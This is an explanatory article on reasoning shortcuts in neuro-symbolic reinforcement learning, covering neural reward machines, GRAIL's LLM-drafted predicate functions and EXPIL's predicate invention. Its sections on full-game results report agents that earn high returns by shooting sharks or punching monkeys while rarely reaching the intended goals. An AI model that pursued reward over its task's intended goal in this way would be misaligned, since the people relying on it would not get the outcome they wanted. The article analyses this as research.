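Reward gives the agent some information about these differences. Suppose a rule sends the kangaroo right if she is left of a ladder. If the function that evaluates "left of a ladder" ignores platforms, she walks toward ladders she can't reach and never gets to her joey. If it compares heights, she can find the right ladder and climb. But many functions can earn the same reward, and some don't match the predicate's name.

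### Why reward doesn't fix a meaning

Suppose an agent learns both the functions and the rules that use them. It might learn "go right if left of the ladder" and "go left if right of the ladder", with the usual meanings. Or it might learn "go right if right of the ladder" and "go left if left of the ladder", with the functions for "left of" and "right of" swapped. Both policies choose the same moves in every state, so they earn the same return, but someone reading the second would think the agent avoids ladders.

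Fixing the rules in advance prevents this swap, because an agent with swapped functions would walk away from the ladder. Other errors remain possible, as Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) show in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* with the example of a car that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network learns both concepts from pictures labeled only with whether the car should stop. If its "red light" output also switches on for pedestrians, the car still stops whenever it should. More pictures don't help, even if they cover every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the correct and the faulty network lead to the same decision in all of them.

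Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the decisions are correct and follow the rules, but the concepts don't mean what their names suggest. It is a case of the symbol-grounding problem, the question of what connects a symbol such as `red_light` to things in the world.

The error becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts. Suppose engineers install the same network in an ambulance and add a rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance may then keep driving when there are pedestrians on the road. A proof that it always stops when `pedestrian` is true wouldn't protect them if the network classifies pedestrians as a red light.

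*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true distribution. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) also describes a cruder failure, in which a network satisfies a rule trivially. For example, two functions that always return 0 satisfy the rule "nobody is both left and right of the same ladder".

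The number of wrong meanings that fit the rules depends on symmetries in those rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example in which a network has to assign a value to each kind of picture, showing the digits 0 to 3. The rules require only that the values for the 0 and 3 pictures add up to 3, and that those for the 1 and 2 pictures do too. If every kind of picture gets a different value, eight assignments satisfy both rules, and only one is correct. Labelling the 1 pictures leaves two assignments, and labelling the 0 pictures as well leaves only the correct one.

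A few well-chosen labels can therefore determine what the rules leave ambiguous. Finding out whether any labels are needed is harder. Takemura and colleagues proved that checking a set of rules for shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

### Swapped names in a reinforcement-learning task

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies an agent that knows its task as a logical formula but has to learn what the formula's symbols refer to. In one grid-world task, the agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door, and must avoid lava. It receives pictures and rewards, but no labels for the objects.

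A reward machine keeps track of the task. It consists of a few stages, such as "nothing yet", "has the pickaxe" and "has both", each with its own reward. In the neural version, a network estimates which item the player is standing on, and the machine updates the probability of each stage:

qₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ · (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

Here q holds the probabilities of the stages, pᵢ is the network's probability for item i, and Mᵢ is a table of the stage changes that item i causes. If the network's first estimate is 0.7 for the pickaxe and 0.3 for the gem, the machine is in "has the pickaxe" with probability 0.7 and in "has the gem" with probability 0.3. Training adjusts the network so that the machine's predicted rewards match the real ones.

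The lava and the door have different consequences, so the network can learn to tell them apart from rewards. The agent may collect the pickaxe and the gem in either order, so if the network swaps the two, the machine still predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such shortcuts "unremovable" because they remain even when the data include every possible observation. Their algorithm finds all of these shortcuts for a given task about 1,000 times faster than the baseline method. According to Marconato and colleagues, it found an extremely high number of them in the formulas that reinforcement-learning researchers commonly use.

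Swapped names do no harm in the original task. They would in a new one that requires only the gem.

Concept labels are an effective remedy, but they cost money. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears that shows where labels are most useful. It trains a group of concept predictors, usually five to ten, to solve the task while encouraging them to learn different meanings. The predictors agree on a concept if the task determines its meaning, so the concepts they disagree on are the ones that need labels. LICORICE also used disagreement, but to find states that its predictors hadn't learned to classify rather than concepts whose meaning was still undetermined.

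A language model is an easier source of meaning, because it has learned from text how people use words like "left". Marconato and colleagues think such models may provide good concepts in some domains, but cite evidence that models which process images can fail to identify basic visual concepts.

### GRAIL: a draft from a language model, corrected by reward

GRAIL avoids the visual part by asking language models only for code. Shindo and colleagues built it from BlendRL, which mixes weighted rules with a neural policy, by replacing BlendRL's hand-written functions for spatial predicates with small neural networks. Each network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, as fractions of the screen's width and height, and returns a truth value between 0 and 1.

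Suppose the kangaroo is 32 pixels to the left of a ladder at the same height, on a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high. The inputs to `left_of` are then −0.2 and 0. If the ladder is one floor higher, which is 48 pixels, the inputs are −0.2 and 0.23. A good `left_of` for Kangaroo returns a value near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. In Seaquest, it should return a value near 1 for both pairs of inputs.

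Each network has about 2,300 parameters, which a reader cannot interpret. But it has only two inputs, so a person can inspect the whole function in a single picture that shows its output for every possible position.

To steer these networks toward the usual meanings, Shindo and colleagues gave GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet a description of the game and had it draft a short Python function for each predicate, with the same inputs and output as the network. In each training iteration, GRAIL compares the network with the draft at 2,401 points, a 49-by-49 grid of relative positions, and measures the difference with binary cross-entropy. Where the draft gives 1, a network output of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and an output of 0.1 adds 2.30. A network that swapped left and right would therefore have a high loss over much of the grid.

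The average over all points and predicates, L_align, becomes part of the training loss:

L = L_BlendRL + c · (1 − f·t/T) · L_align

c is the strength of the alignment, t the current training step, T the total number of steps, and f a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far the alignment fades. With c = 0.3 and f = 1, L_align has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The draft has the most influence early in training, when the agent has received little reward, and later rewards can correct it.

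BlendRL trains everything at once, but GRAIL can't easily do so because of a circular dependency. An agent can't tell whether a rule is useful before it knows what the rule's predicates mean, and it learns what they mean only through the rules. GRAIL therefore trains in two stages:

1. **Concepts.** The neural policy is off, the rule weights are fixed, and the games have no enemies (a HackAtari modification). Only major goals earn reward, such as reaching the joey or rescuing six divers. This stage lasts 10 million steps.
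2. **The full game.** The enemies return. The functions from the first stage stay frozen, while the neural policy and the blending weights train from scratch for 60 million steps.

Freezing the functions stops short-term rewards, such as points for punching monkeys, from changing what "left" means. It also prevents the agent from correcting a function that turns out to be wrong in the full game.

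### Results without enemies

The table shows average returns after the first stage, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| Source of the functions | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (BlendRL) | 3,683 ± 29 | 983 ± 93 |
| GRAIL with Claude's drafts | 3,625 ± 36 | 981 ± 162 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's drafts | 3,540 ± 131 | 874 ± 40 |
| Reward alone, no alignment | 1,280 ± 372 | 953 ± 14 |
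| GPT-4o's drafts, unchanged | 1,112 ± 40 | 783 ± 63 |
| Claude's drafts, unchanged | 910 ± 63 | 559 ± 46 |
| None (neural PPO, no rules) | 1,045 ± 577 | 453 ± 93 |

In Kangaroo, combining reward with a draft nearly matched the experts, but neither was enough on its own. In Seaquest, reward alone came within 30 points of the experts. Aligning with Claude's drafts raised the score by about that much, well within the spread between runs, and aligning with GPT-4o's drafts lowered it. Shindo and colleagues also tried four alignment strengths and reported the best, which gave the agents with alignment an advantage over those without it.

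One possible reason for the difference is how often the agents received reward. GRAIL's agents reached more than 20 goals per episode in Seaquest but only two in Kangaroo, where the player has to climb several floors to reach a goal. An agent depends more on a sensible starting point when it receives reward less often.

In Skiing, where scores closer to zero are better, GRAIL improved on Claude's drafts (−5,021 against −5,388) but not on GPT-4o's (−5,253 against −5,171).

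Pictures of the functions show what was wrong with the drafts. In Kangaroo, GPT-4o's version of "left of the ladder" covered almost the full width of a floor but too little height. Claude's extended over almost the full height of the screen and stopped abruptly at a certain horizontal distance from the ladder. The learned functions followed the platforms. In Skiing, the function that GRAIL learned from Claude's draft was true mainly above each flag and to one side, so it responded before the player reached the flag. The pictures are from the best training run, but Shindo and colleagues report similar patterns in the others.

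They also tracked the alignment loss during training in Kangaroo. The agents reached more goals as their functions moved away from the drafts, and they learned faster when the alignment faded. A low alignment loss therefore does not indicate a good concept. A high loss could mean that the agent has adapted the concept to the game or that it has lost the concept's meaning, so a person still has to look at the picture to tell which.

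### Return and goals in the full games

With enemies present, the agents with the highest returns did not reach the most goals. In Kangaroo, GRAIL with Claude's drafts had the highest return, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per episode, compared with 3.48 for BlendRL with expert functions. In Seaquest, BlendRL had the highest return, 4,706, but never rescued all six divers. Only GRAIL did, 1.05 times per episode with GPT-4o's drafts.

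Each figure again averages only three training runs. The ranking by return may also depend on the set-up, since BlendRL's own paper reported 12,619 points in a modified version of Kangaroo.

The training reward probably explains part of this result. In the second stage, completing a level earned 20 points and every other reward counted as 1. If a full rescue in Seaquest counts as completing a level, shooting 21 sharks earns more than saving six divers. Better concepts can't correct that incentive, just as editing the rules couldn't stop the kangaroo from punching monkeys for points.

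The difference in Kangaroo is harder to explain. GRAIL's functions performed as well as the expert functions when there were no enemies, and they stayed frozen afterwards. The agents may have failed to reach the joey because the neural policy had too much control, or because the functions weren't accurate enough once monkeys forced the player into unusual positions. Shindo and colleagues suggest that the expert functions fit the game's goals better, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

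GRAIL's learned function for "close to an enemy" in Seaquest improved on BlendRL's hand-written one. It covers a wide horizontal band, which makes sense because enemies enter from the sides. BlendRL's function is almost uniform across the screen, which fits the code printed in its appendix. The first stage has no enemies, so GRAIL must have learned its function in the second, and apparently not every function was frozen.

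### Wrong meanings that still earn reward

Some of GRAIL's functions in Kangaroo were wrong even though the agents' returns were reasonable. In several cases, "left of the ladder" and "right of the ladder" were true when the player was beside a different ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased toward the top platform, even for ladders on lower floors. Shindo and colleagues think this happened because reaching the top earns so much more than anything else. Such errors mostly appeared when the alignment was too weak.

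These faults arise because the function is learned from reward. If a fixed rule sends the player right when she is left of a ladder, training pushes the function to be true wherever going right leads to more reward. Those positions are mostly to the left of a ladder on the same platform, but they can include others. The same training produced the useful change in Skiing, where steering before reaching the flag earns more reward. The wording of the rules is the same in both cases, so a reader would need the picture to tell a refinement from a mistake.

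GRAIL learns only one part of a readable policy. The rest still comes from outside:

- the list of predicates and their names
- the rules, which a language model writes in the same way as for BlendRL
- the types and positions of the objects, which OCAtari reads from the game's memory
- the simplified games and the choice of goals for the first stage

It also learns only spatial relations between two objects, so someone still has to supply a function for "oxygen is low". Although a single prompt per game was enough, Shindo and colleagues didn't test deliberately faulty drafts. A draft that confuses left and right could mislead the agent early in training, when the alignment is strongest.

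### Inventing predicates

GRAIL is given a concept's name and learns a function for it. In predicate invention, an algorithm builds new predicates without being given their names, and keeps those that help to explain or choose actions. Jiang and Luo used a block-stacking program that did this by combining existing predicates, and they couldn't find a meaning for one of the new predicates.

*EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) builds predicates from measurements instead. It receives the distance and direction between any two objects and can check whether an object exists. It divides each measurement into narrow ranges and turns each range into a candidate predicate, such as "the enemy's distance from the player is between 4% and 5% of the maximum". In GetOut, 100 ranges for distance and 90 for direction produced more than 800 candidates.

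Next, it compares the candidates with recordings of a trained neural agent, using 800 states for each action. Every candidate gets two scores per action:

- **Necessity** is its average truth value in states where the teacher chose the action.
- **Sufficiency** is 1 minus its average truth value in states where the teacher chose something else.

Suppose the teacher jumped in 800 states and did something else in 1,600. If a candidate predicate is true in 80 of the jump states and 16 of the others, its necessity for jumping is 0.10 and its sufficiency is 0.99. Despite their names, both scores only measure how often a predicate accompanies the teacher's action. For example, a predicate that is always true has a necessity of 1 for every action.

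Narrow ranges rarely apply, so their necessity is usually low. In GetOut, fewer than 2% of the candidates had a necessity above 0.1 for any given action. EXPIL therefore also joins ranges of the same measurement with "or". If four non-overlapping ranges each have the scores above, the combined predicate has a necessity of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.96. Joining all 100 distance ranges would raise necessity to 1 but reduce sufficiency to 0. EXPIL starts with such a broad predicate and repeatedly removes the least useful range until sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold.

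A search then combines the remaining predicates into rules, and the agent learns the rules' weights from reward, as in NUDGE. The table shows the average scores.

| Game | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE without its predicates | EXPIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut | −22.5 | 3.8 | −26.1 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Loot | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| 3Fishes | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

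Sha and colleagues withheld the task-specific predicates from NUDGE, so its poor scores show how much it depends on them. In its own study, NUDGE scored 5.66 in Loot with hand-written predicates. If the two set-ups are comparable, the hand-written predicates were still better than the invented ones. EXPIL did best in GetOut, where earlier hand-written predicates used a single threshold for "close" to decide when to jump.

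### Can a reader name them?

One invented predicate in GetOut, `InvP1`, combines four ranges and is true when the enemy's distance is between 4% and 8% of the maximum. Sha and colleagues interpret this as a safe distance for jumping, so a reader could rename the predicate "enemy at jumping distance". Its exact definition would still show what it computes, whereas in GRAIL a concept's name may not match the function it labels.

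The rules that use `InvP1` are harder to interpret. One makes the agent jump if `InvP1` is true, the key no longer exists, and the door's direction is between 184 and 188 degrees. Each condition is clear, but it isn't obvious why the rule should exclude a direction of 190 degrees. The narrow range may only reflect where the door usually was when the teacher jumped.

The policies also have many rules to read: 27 in GetOut, 59 in 3Fishes and 101 in Loot, where NUDGE used eight. When several rules apply at once, the policy uses learned weights to choose between them, and Sha and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't explain this choice. They report no test of whether people could name the predicates or understand the policies.

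The candidates also depend on how the teacher behaves. In Pong, if the teacher follows the opponent's paddle, predicates about that paddle would score highly. A reader could easily name these predicates and might notice the shortcut, but the method would still treat them as useful.

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) extends the pickaxe-and-gem approach to agents that don't know the task's formula. They learn both the stages of the task and the symbols from their own exploration, so the symbols have no names. A person can name them afterwards by comparing them with labelled examples. But as Marconato and colleagues point out, this works only if each symbol matches one real concept. If the network uses a single symbol for both the gem and the pickaxe, renaming it can't separate them.
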